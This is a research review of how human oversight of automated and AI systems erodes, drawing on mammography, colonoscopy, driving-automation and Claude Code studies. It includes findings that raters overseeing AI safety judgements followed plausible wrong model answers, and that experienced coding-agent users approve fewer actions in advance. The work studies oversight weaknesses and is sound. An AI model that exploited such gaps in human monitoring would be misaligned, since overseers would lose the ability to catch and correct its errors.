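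The seven per cent figure may seem much milder than the figures for mammograms partly because the studies count different things. If advice is wrong in 12 of 40 cases and turns three correct judgements into errors, those errors make up 7.5 per cent of all cases and 25 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. A hospital needs the first figure to know how much damage the system does overall, and the second to know how well its staff guard against wrong advice.

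The pathologists' final estimates gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate. This may not be excessive, since Rosbach and colleagues cite the principle that people should generally move about halfway towards advice that is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. The harm comes from moving just as far towards bad advice.

In the largest of the recent experiments, AI help again improved results where the AI was right and worsened them where it was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The 3,957 questions resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three raters voted on each question. On questions that the language model Sonnet got wrong by itself, unaided raters were right 36.7 per cent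 of the time, while raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6 per cent of the time. When the model Gemini instead split questions into parts and suggested answers to them, the share fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on questions that Gemini got wrong.

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions. Unaided raters answered about 500 of these correctly, and raters with Sonnet's help answered about 280 correctly. Accuracy on all the questions barely changed, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with it, because the help raised accuracy by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that raters with help got more than 200 fewer questions right where Sonnet was wrong.

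Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the drop. The advice on screen also sometimes differed from the answer they used to classify a question. For example, on some factual questions, the model they scored could search the web, but the version that assisted the raters could not.

The raters do not seem to have been just deferring to a machine. They saw the candidate answers in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one on a set of questions about lying, and 16 per cent on a set about emotional conversations. Picking at random from the three would have done better. Wrong answers that the model prefers evidently seem plausible to people too, and hiding the model's confidence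 does not prevent this.

### How far practice differs from the laboratory

One reasonable objection is that a hospital would not buy an AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. Radiologists in an experiment also know that their mistakes will not harm patients, and a simulated tool may make different errors from a real one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

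The review also describes a randomised trial, MASAI, in which radiologists read the mammograms of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme either with AI support or by standard double reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). AI can evidently be useful in practice despite the bias in Dratsch's experiment.

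But a good overall result does not show that radiologists catch the AI's errors, as the raters' unchanged accuracy in Shi's study illustrates. The total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. If readers go wrong on 80 per cent of bad suggestions, an AI that errs on 30 per cent of mammograms leads to 24 wrong ratings in every 100, while one that errs on 2 per cent leads to fewer than two, even though the readers are no better at catching its errors.

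A lower error rate could make radiologists worse at catching the system's errors. Radiologists who meet 12 errors in 40 cases have many chances to discover that the system is fallible. With one error in every 50 cases, they would have far fewer, and according to the continuous feedback account they would check less as a result. The experiment's high error rate therefore exaggerates the harm to patients, but it may understate how readily people follow the system when it is wrong.

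### Why a later measurement needs an early one

In their first session, Dratsch's moderately experienced readers gave the right rating on only 24.8 per cent of the mammograms that the simulated AI had deliberately rated wrongly. If a hospital ran a similar test on radiologists who had used an AI system for five years and they scored about a quarter, that result alone would not show that their dependence had grown. They might have been at that level all along, or they might have started lower and improved.

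The experiments also cast doubt on the start of Longterm Wiki's timeline, in which staff check 60 to 80 per cent of the AI's outputs during the first two years. If a check exposed an error six times in ten, as in the accounts office, staff would catch 36 to 48 per cent of wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, two of Dratsch's three groups gave correct ratings much less often than that, within about an hour of first using the system. Not every organisation, then, begins with a period of healthy scepticism.

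If people catch only a fifth of the errors at the start, that figure has little room to fall, and growing dependence might show up in other measures. Radiologists might spend less time on each image, or they might read less well with the AI switched off. Researchers examined performance without AI among endoscopists in Poland. A hospital would also need early measurements of reading time and unaided performance, preferably from the same people and on cases of similar difficulty. It would have to take them very early, since monitoring in the flight simulator had already deteriorated after 20 minutes.

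## Drivers using partial automation for four weeks

The flight simulator experiment recorded people's monitoring for two hours. Other researchers have recorded it for a month on public roads, in cars with partial automation. The automation controls steering and speed, but the driver stays responsible and has to watch the road. Driving is very different from approving invoices, but monitoring is easier to observe in a car. A clerk can have a purchase order open without reading it, and nobody would know. Cameras in a car can show whether a driver is steering, holding a phone or looking at the road, and they can film the same person from the first trip onwards.

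### The first trial and its correction

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and a set distance from the car in front. The other ten drove a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, steering the car along the middle of its lane. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics, such as a phone, or took their hands off the wheel.

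According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. Once they were used to it, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The second figure compares driving with Pilot Assist to driving manually, so it doesn't show whether drivers took their hands off the wheel more often over time.

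Both figures later changed. The researchers found errors in the coding of the Volvo footage and recoded all of it. They also dropped the Range Rover drivers, whose footage had not gone through the same checks, so the published paper covers only ten people. In its correction, IIHS says these ten were more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The figure of 17 probably comes from the comparison with manual driving. In a later report on the same drivers, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times those in manual driving, but only 9.6 times those in the first two weeks. These drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and 6.2 per cent in the second half.

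The Volvo drivers were no more disengaged with adaptive cruise control alone than in manual driving. This suggests that lane centring causes the extra disengagement, but only four of the ten still used cruise control by itself once they knew the car, and only rarely.

### Two groups that changed and one that was distracted from the start

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the later report, covers three groups of Volvo drivers. Group A is the original ten. Groups B and C, with ten and nine drivers, borrowed the same cars later. This time the researchers counted eating, drinking and grooming as distractions, along with handling electronics, and treated hands off the wheel separately. The table shows the share of driving time that drivers spent distracted and the hours of Pilot Assist use that the researchers analysed.

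| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the last two. Drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist throughout the month.

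These results weaken the claim that drivers relax over a month. Group A cannot confirm the original finding because it is the original sample, and on the broader measure its increase in the odds of distraction is not statistically significant (a factor of 3.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.96 to 11.2). Group B repeats the pattern, with a significant increase by a factor of 4.4, but group C does not. Groups A and B also changed in different ways. Group A handled phones more and let go of the wheel more. Group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less, but the share of its Pilot Assist time spent eating, grooming or doing similar things rose from 1.1 to 24 per cent.

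Group B's result is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, its ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total and were distracted for about nine of them. In the first two weeks, they were distracted for about 11 minutes out of 144. The share rose because undistracted use fell by about 80 per cent, from 133 minutes to 27, while distracted use fell much less. This could happen without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose a careful driver who is never distracted and a careless one who is distracted 20 per cent of the time each use the system for an hour. Together they are distracted 10 per cent of the time. If the careful driver then stops using it, the figure rises to 20 per cent, although neither driver has become less careful. Reagan and colleagues think that some drivers did try the system cautiously and then give it up.

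Group C may have changed too quickly for the study to detect. Its drivers averaged about two hours with Pilot Assist in the analysed footage from the first two weeks, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If people relax after about ten minutes of use, groups A and B would do so around the middle of the month and group C within its first few days. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that group C may have become distracted sooner because its drivers drove extensively on highways, where the system works well. Plotting distraction against hours of use instead of weeks would help test this.

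Other explanations are possible, though. Group C drove after two software updates, and the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways. Group C's training also emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist, whereas groups A and B had heard more about the system's limitations. As in Nourani's experiment, this emphasis may have made people less cautious from the start.

Drivers may also become more distracted as they get used to a borrowed car, since groups A and C became more distracted even when driving manually, with the automation off. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues followed drivers for six to eight weeks. According to a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), these drivers did more secondary tasks over time, but the increase did not clearly depend on whether they were using the automation. They may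 have been getting comfortable with multitasking in the research cars. But warnings from the automation became more frequent, which the foundation interprets as a sign of more relaxed monitoring.

### Learning to answer the car's reminders

A companion study by IIHS and MIT, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), examined warnings. It observed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Autopilot used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. When it detected none for a while, it displayed a silent reminder to apply slight force to the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the alerts became louder and more urgent. If there was still no response, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

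The drivers received 3,858 of these warnings in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders that did not escalate rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. The rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Drivers were locked out of Autopilot nine times in the first week and once in the fourth, though one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts over the month.

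Footage from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it suggests that the drivers became less attentive, even though escalations became less common. For reminders that did not escalate, the share of this time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Time looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did time on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put them back after a reminder, but they let go again about a second sooner once it had ended. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the car would respond.

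Drivers could satisfy the reminder by nudging the wheel or turning a dial, without monitoring anything. In about 3 per cent of cases, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The sensor also missed people who were holding the wheel, so about half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on it. The reminder also drew attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time before a reminder appeared, but only 56 per cent of the time while it was on the screen, because many of them looked at the display.

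The accounts office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the software requires the clerk to tick a box confirming that she has opened the purchase order, and alerts her manager if she doesn't. She might soon tick every box without opening any orders, and the company's records would then show a verification rate of 100 per cent. According to the change of oversight method account, experienced users learn where a system fails and focus their checks there. These drivers instead learned when the car would check on them, which does not help them notice an impending collision.

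The study still gives some reason for optimism about safeguards, because drivers changed their behaviour to avoid the escalated warnings. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Mueller believes better safeguards are needed to turn this change into more attentive driving. It is unclear whether attention fell over whole trips, because the researchers coded only the periods around the warnings.

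### New users and experienced owners

A month is short compared with the years that people spend with a car. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a Virginia Tech study for the AAA Foundation, compared 30 owners, filmed in their own cars for about a year, with 120 people who borrowed cars for four weeks. Most of the borrowers had little or no experience of driving automation. The researchers analysed ten-second clips of the owners and 15-second clips of the borrowers. Dividing the average time with eyes off the road by the length of the clips gives these shares:

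| Drivers | Eyes off the road, automation on | Eyes off the road, automation off |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 20% | 13% |
| Borrowers | 17% | 18% |

When the automation was on, the owners looked away more and the borrowers looked away slightly less. Dunn and colleagues explain this with three phases of use. In the novelty phase, drivers test the system on the road and may not fully trust it. In the post-novelty operational phase, they roughly understand the system and may start to rely on it too much. In the experienced user phase, they use it often and know it well, and having so little to do may make them drowsy or inattentive. Like the wiki's stages for organisations, these phases are a proposal, and the researchers did not observe anyone passing from one to the next.

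The comparison only weakly supports the phases. With the automation on, experienced owners looked away only slightly more than the newcomers, who had borrowed their cars. Most of the contrast comes from driving without automation, when the owners were considerably more attentive than the borrowers. Experience was also not the only difference between the groups, since the borrowers had received thorough training and were driving unfamiliar cars, while the owners had chosen to buy or lease cars with these systems.

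Some other results fit the phases badly. The researchers thought it reasonable to assume the novelty phase lasts at least several weeks, but group C in the Volvo trial was heavily distracted within its first two. They associated drowsiness with experienced use, but found signs of it in 5.4 per cent of the borrowers' clips with the automation fully on and in only 0.6 per cent of the owners' trips. Without the five owners who had had their cars for less than three months, the odds of an owner doing a visual or manual task were twice as high with the automation on as with it off, compared with 1.8 times as high for all 30 owners. The difference is in the direction expected from the phases, but it is small.

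It is also unclear how much of the owners' distraction was a mistake. Dunn and colleagues point out that a driver who is going to use a phone anyway is better off doing it with the automation on, and may switch it on for that purpose. The owners' rate of crashes and near-crashes did not differ significantly with the automation on. Dunn and colleagues also cite early MIT research in which Tesla drivers anticipated difficult situations or reacted to them immediately. All this is consistent with drivers adjusting rationally to the automation. However, Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who took up other tasks failed to recover when the automation unexpectedly failed, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for a failure. Drivers may choose quiet moments to look away and still miss a rare failure that begins then.

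Surveys cover a longer period, but they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* reports that drivers' trust in assistive technology grew over those years. Drivers may have trusted the technology more without watching the road any less.

### What is different in an organisation

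Drivers look away even though they may be injured within seconds, which suggests that a personal stake in the outcome does not guarantee careful monitoring. A clerk who stops monitoring mostly risks her employer's money. Drivers also see many of the automation's mistakes as they happen, such as when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Mistakes in the office can stay hidden, so the clerk has fewer reminders to pay attention.

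The drivers had no colleagues passing on their own trust or doubts, and no manager setting a target. They could usually check the automation in a moment by looking up, whereas a clerk with a long queue may have to spend ten minutes checking a purchase order. The drivers also chose when to use the automation, while staff at a firm may not have that choice.

The trials did not test whether people had become worse at driving without automation, so they provide little evidence about skill erosion. The Volvo drivers also did more than three fifths of their analysed driving manually, which gave them plenty of practice, whereas a clerk whose software processes every invoice might get none.

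## Polish endoscopists before and after AI assistance

A study of Polish doctors compared their performance without AI before and after they began using AI on other patients. The car trials did not measure unaided performance.

The endoscopists were performing colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly drawing the tube out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that may become cancer, and can often remove them straight away. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. The AI analyses the camera's picture during the examination and highlights anything that looks like a growth. It can only mark what is in the camera's view, so the doctor still has to look behind the folds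 of the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations performed without AI (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later figure excludes each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times those before the introduction (95 per cent confidence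 interval 0.53 to 0.89).

These figures measure how well doctors performed without AI, not automation bias. Budzyń and colleagues did not count how often doctors followed the AI's false alarms or overlooked growths it had failed to mark. A doctor who got worse at searching alone could still judge the AI's marks well, but she would be less likely to notice an adenoma the AI had missed.

### How the centres assigned examinations

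The doctors did not choose when to use the AI. Their centres belonged to ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, in which the equipment automatically switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The patients in Budzyń's study had come for diagnosis or follow-up, not for screening, and got whichever setting applied that day. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that Budzyń's paper does not make clear whether the trial randomised every patient in the later non-AI group.

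Even perfect randomisation would not ensure that the main comparison is fair. Assigning AI by date makes patients on AI days similar to patients on other days in the same months, but it does not make winter patients similar to autumn patients.

In the later months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the 734 examinations with AI. This is surprisingly low. It is only 2.9 points higher than the rate without AI, which could easily be chance, and it is lower than the 28.4 per cent they found before they had any AI, although that difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. AI usually raises detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points across 20 randomised trials, and *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a gain in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. So something may have lowered detection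 in Poland both with and without AI. These figures do not support one expert's reading of the paper, published by the Science Media Centre, that AI "still spots more cancers overall".

### Lost skill, lower effort or different patients

The adenoma detection rate is the product of two quantities:

detection rate = (share of patients who have an adenoma) × (share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one).

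The study measured only the detection rate, which is the share of patients who had an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctors found one. If 40 per cent of the autumn patients had an adenoma and the doctors found one in 71 per cent of them, the rate would be 28.4 per cent. It would fall to 22.4 per cent in winter if adenomas were just as common but the doctors found one in only 56 per cent of the patients who had them. It would fall just as far if the doctors still found one in 71 per cent of those patients but only 31.5 per cent of the winter patients had an adenoma.

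If the doctors did get worse, they either lost skill or made less effort. A doctor who has lost skill finds fewer adenomas even when she tries as hard as before, and she needs practice to recover. A doctor who makes less effort could still find them but searches less carefully when the AI is unavailable, perhaps because she has got used to waiting for a box to appear. Only the loss of skill would be "deskilling", the word Budzyń and colleagues use in their title, yet their explanation is mostly about effort. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

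It is hard to believe that the doctors lost skill this quickly. They did an average of about 39 each of the AI-assisted examinations included in the study, plus their share of the 400 that the researchers left out. It is unclear how so few could undo decades of practice, especially when the same doctors still worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations.

Reduced effort could set in faster than a loss of skill, and some experimental evidence suggests that AI does reduce effort. Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy footage when AI was marking it. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Detection can also change within a day, which is too quick for a loss of skill to be the reason. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma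 detection*, an analysis of 1,700 examinations in Montreal, found that detection with AI fell from 49.9 per cent in a doctor's first three examinations of the day to 39.9 per cent in later ones. Without AI it stayed at about 40 per cent all day. However, the Montreal decline happened while the AI was on, so it doesn't show whether detection also falls on days when the AI is off, which is the question in the Polish case.

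The change in detection may reflect differences between the patients. Those examined after AI arrived were slightly younger (a median of 59 years instead of 62), and 45 per cent were men instead of 38 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more men should have meant more adenomas, and they adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60. They were less able to account for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 35 per cent of the earlier patients and 40 per cent of the later ones. Detection can vary considerably with that reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 per cent of those with symptoms.

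Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres could then take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Total workload may not have risen, because the screening examinations had stopped. But people who had spent months on a waiting list may have differed from the patients of the previous autumn. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so we cannot tell from it whether they hurried.

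The size of the fall also depended heavily on the centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After, without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, and chance could explain it. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4. There is no obvious reason why AI should harm women's unaided performance five times as much as men's. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may partly explain the centres' results. A centre whose rate is unusually high for three months, partly by luck, will probably have a lower rate in the next three.

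The number of adenomas recorded per affected patient does not settle whether doctors had begun to overlook adenomas or fewer patients had them. If doctors had begun to overlook adenomas, this number would probably have fallen slightly, because they would have missed some in patients who had several. If fewer patients had adenomas, it could have stayed the same. It was 1.91 before and 1.92 after, but with a margin of error of about 0.35 in each direction, a small decline could have gone undetected.

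Better data could separate the explanations. A second doctor could repeat some examinations immediately and count the adenomas the first one missed, so that differences between patients would not affect the comparison. Data from centres without AI in the same months would show any effect of the season or the suspended screening programme. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from lower effort by showing doctors the same recorded examinations before and after they start using AI, and paying them for accuracy. A doctor who still does well on the recordings but finds fewer adenomas in the clinic has kept her skill. Inspection times and eye tracking on days without AI would then show whether she was searching less carefully.

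### Objections and replies

Zhou regards the patients as a major concern and thinks the missing inspection times could matter a great deal. She also notes that the doctors' overall detection rate without AI, 25.7 per cent, is well below the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not carry over to the United States. Sánchez lists time trends and seasonal variation among the remaining explanations. The researchers had anticipated some of these objections, arguing that they had kept the period short to limit changes over time and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to drift by themselves within a few months. That is a fair response to the concern about ordinary drift in skill, but it doesn't address changes in the patients. It also counts against the idea that AI eroded the doctors' skills, unless AI does so much faster than anything else.

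Budzyń and colleagues also concluded that if using AI on some days makes doctors worse on others, earlier trials that compared days with and without AI exaggerated its benefit. Zhou replied that this is difficult to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI.

The journal printed several letters in December 2025. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the paper, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but dispute that it is a reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement at the bedside, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and attend to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing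 the whole lining of the bowel. Their claim that the study shows this reallocation already happening goes too far, because the study measured a fall in one activity and no gain in any other. They also recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, which would be useful however the results are interpreted.

In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about the detection of serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer and that Budzyń and colleagues left out of the detection rate. They worry even more that endoscopists will look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the effect might be larger if serrated lesions were counted. They call their work "hypothesis-generating" and want clinical trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. The journal's accompanying comment was much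 less cautious, calling the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

Interviews with other endoscopists also raise doubts about whether such experienced doctors rely much on AI. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used similar systems. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career endoscopists did their own searching and learned over time to ignore false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system, although some tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

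The Polish doctors had 28 years of experience on average, so many were probably closer to the last group, but their equipment switched the AI on whether they wanted it or not. If they disliked it as much as the Canadians did, over-reliance would be a less plausible explanation for the fall in detection. However, Barkun and colleagues did not measure detection, and they call their findings preliminary. They also compared interviews with people at different career stages, so they cannot establish that a doctor's use of AI changes in this way as she gains experience with it.

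### Longer studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, matched on patient characteristics. They tracked detection with a running total that rises when results beat a target and falls when they miss it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of examinations before the AI arrived kept improving even without it, while those who had started below 25 per cent showed no significant change without it.

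Three years is long enough for a gradual loss of skill to show, so this result is evidence against one. But the doctors may have improved for ordinary reasons over that time, which could have hidden some harm from the AI, and the study had no comparison group that never used it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomes the result as reassuring, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because all 19 were experienced.

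In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, which is too large for the AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. This is plausible, but such differences could also have affected the detection rates.

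Pedersen and colleagues tested what happens when endoscopists stop using AI. In Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
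| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a moderate decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because they had on average about 17 months of further practice between their first and last phases, and some performed very few examinations at the end.

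The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once AI is gone. That would fit well with doctors making less effort, since a doctor who knows the AI is not coming back has no reason to wait for it. Lost skill could also recover with practice, but detection should then have been low in the first weeks after the AI was removed. Comparing those weeks with later ones would test this.

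The Norwegian researchers could also have missed a similar decline because they counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination, so their decline was mostly in the detection of smaller or less dangerous growths.

People who learn with AI from the beginning might develop differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later independent work. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials, identifies performance without AI after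 such training as the priority for future research.

### A fall within three months

In Longterm Wiki's stage table, staff retain 95 to 100 per cent of their skill during the first two years, and skill atrophy becomes the main mechanism only after five. The Polish detection rate fell by 21 per cent of its original value within about three months. If that were lost skill, and the loss continued at the same pace, doctors would lose about 61 per cent of their skill in a year. At the wiki's best estimate of 15 per cent a year, detection would have fallen only from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent in three months.

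The Polish result is uncertain enough that this gap may be smaller. A fall of 1.6 points, at the small end of the confidence interval, corresponds to a loss of about 21 per cent a year, which is within the wiki's range of 10 to 25 per cent. The fall would still have come earlier than the stage table places it. If skill were eroding at that rate, the Japanese doctors should also have shown a clear decline after three years, unless ordinary learning had offset it.

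If the fall in the Polish endoscopists' performance is real, lower effort explains it better than lost skill. Effort can drop within weeks, without the organisation passing through stages, and can recover just as quickly. The study is a poor test of what happens to skills after years of disuse, because these doctors never stopped practising.

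## Programmers supervising Claude Code as they gain experience

The AI systems in the mammography and colonoscopy studies only advised doctors, who then decided what to do, whereas a coding agent acts by itself. A programmer describes what she wants, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on her computer until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or she interrupts it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code and has published data on how people's supervision of it changes with experience.

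Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. Users can instead let it work without asking by switching on full automatic approval. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the individual and team plans start by default in a mode where an automated check approves or blocks each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The data on experience come from before this change.

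Suppose the accounts office bought an agent that pays invoices itself. With manual approval, it would ask the clerk before each payment. With automatic approval, it would pay unless she stopped it. If she ignored it then, every wrong payment would go through, whereas ignoring software that only advises leaves the invoice unpaid. She would also have to spot a mistake while the agent was still working. Programmers often have a later chance to catch errors, when a colleague reviews new code before it becomes part of the product.

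### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and measures experience by the number of sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and the figure was over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The published curve rises gradually, which fits continuous feedback better than staged decline. However, Anthropic smoothed the curve, which can hide a sudden jump.

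Interruptions also became more common. Anthropic counted them by turn, the period from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also cautions policymakers that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer.

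On a less favourable reading, experienced users see far fewer of the agent's actions before they happen, and their extra interruptions make up for little of the loss. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average. Anthropic has also since reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. If half of the actions needed permission, a new user would see 500 requests over 100 turns, reject 15 of them and interrupt 5 turns. An experienced user with automatic approval on would see no requests and interrupt 9 turns, making 9 interventions in total compared with the new user's 20.

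Programmers often interrupt Claude Code for reasons other than errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions and found that 32 per cent were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

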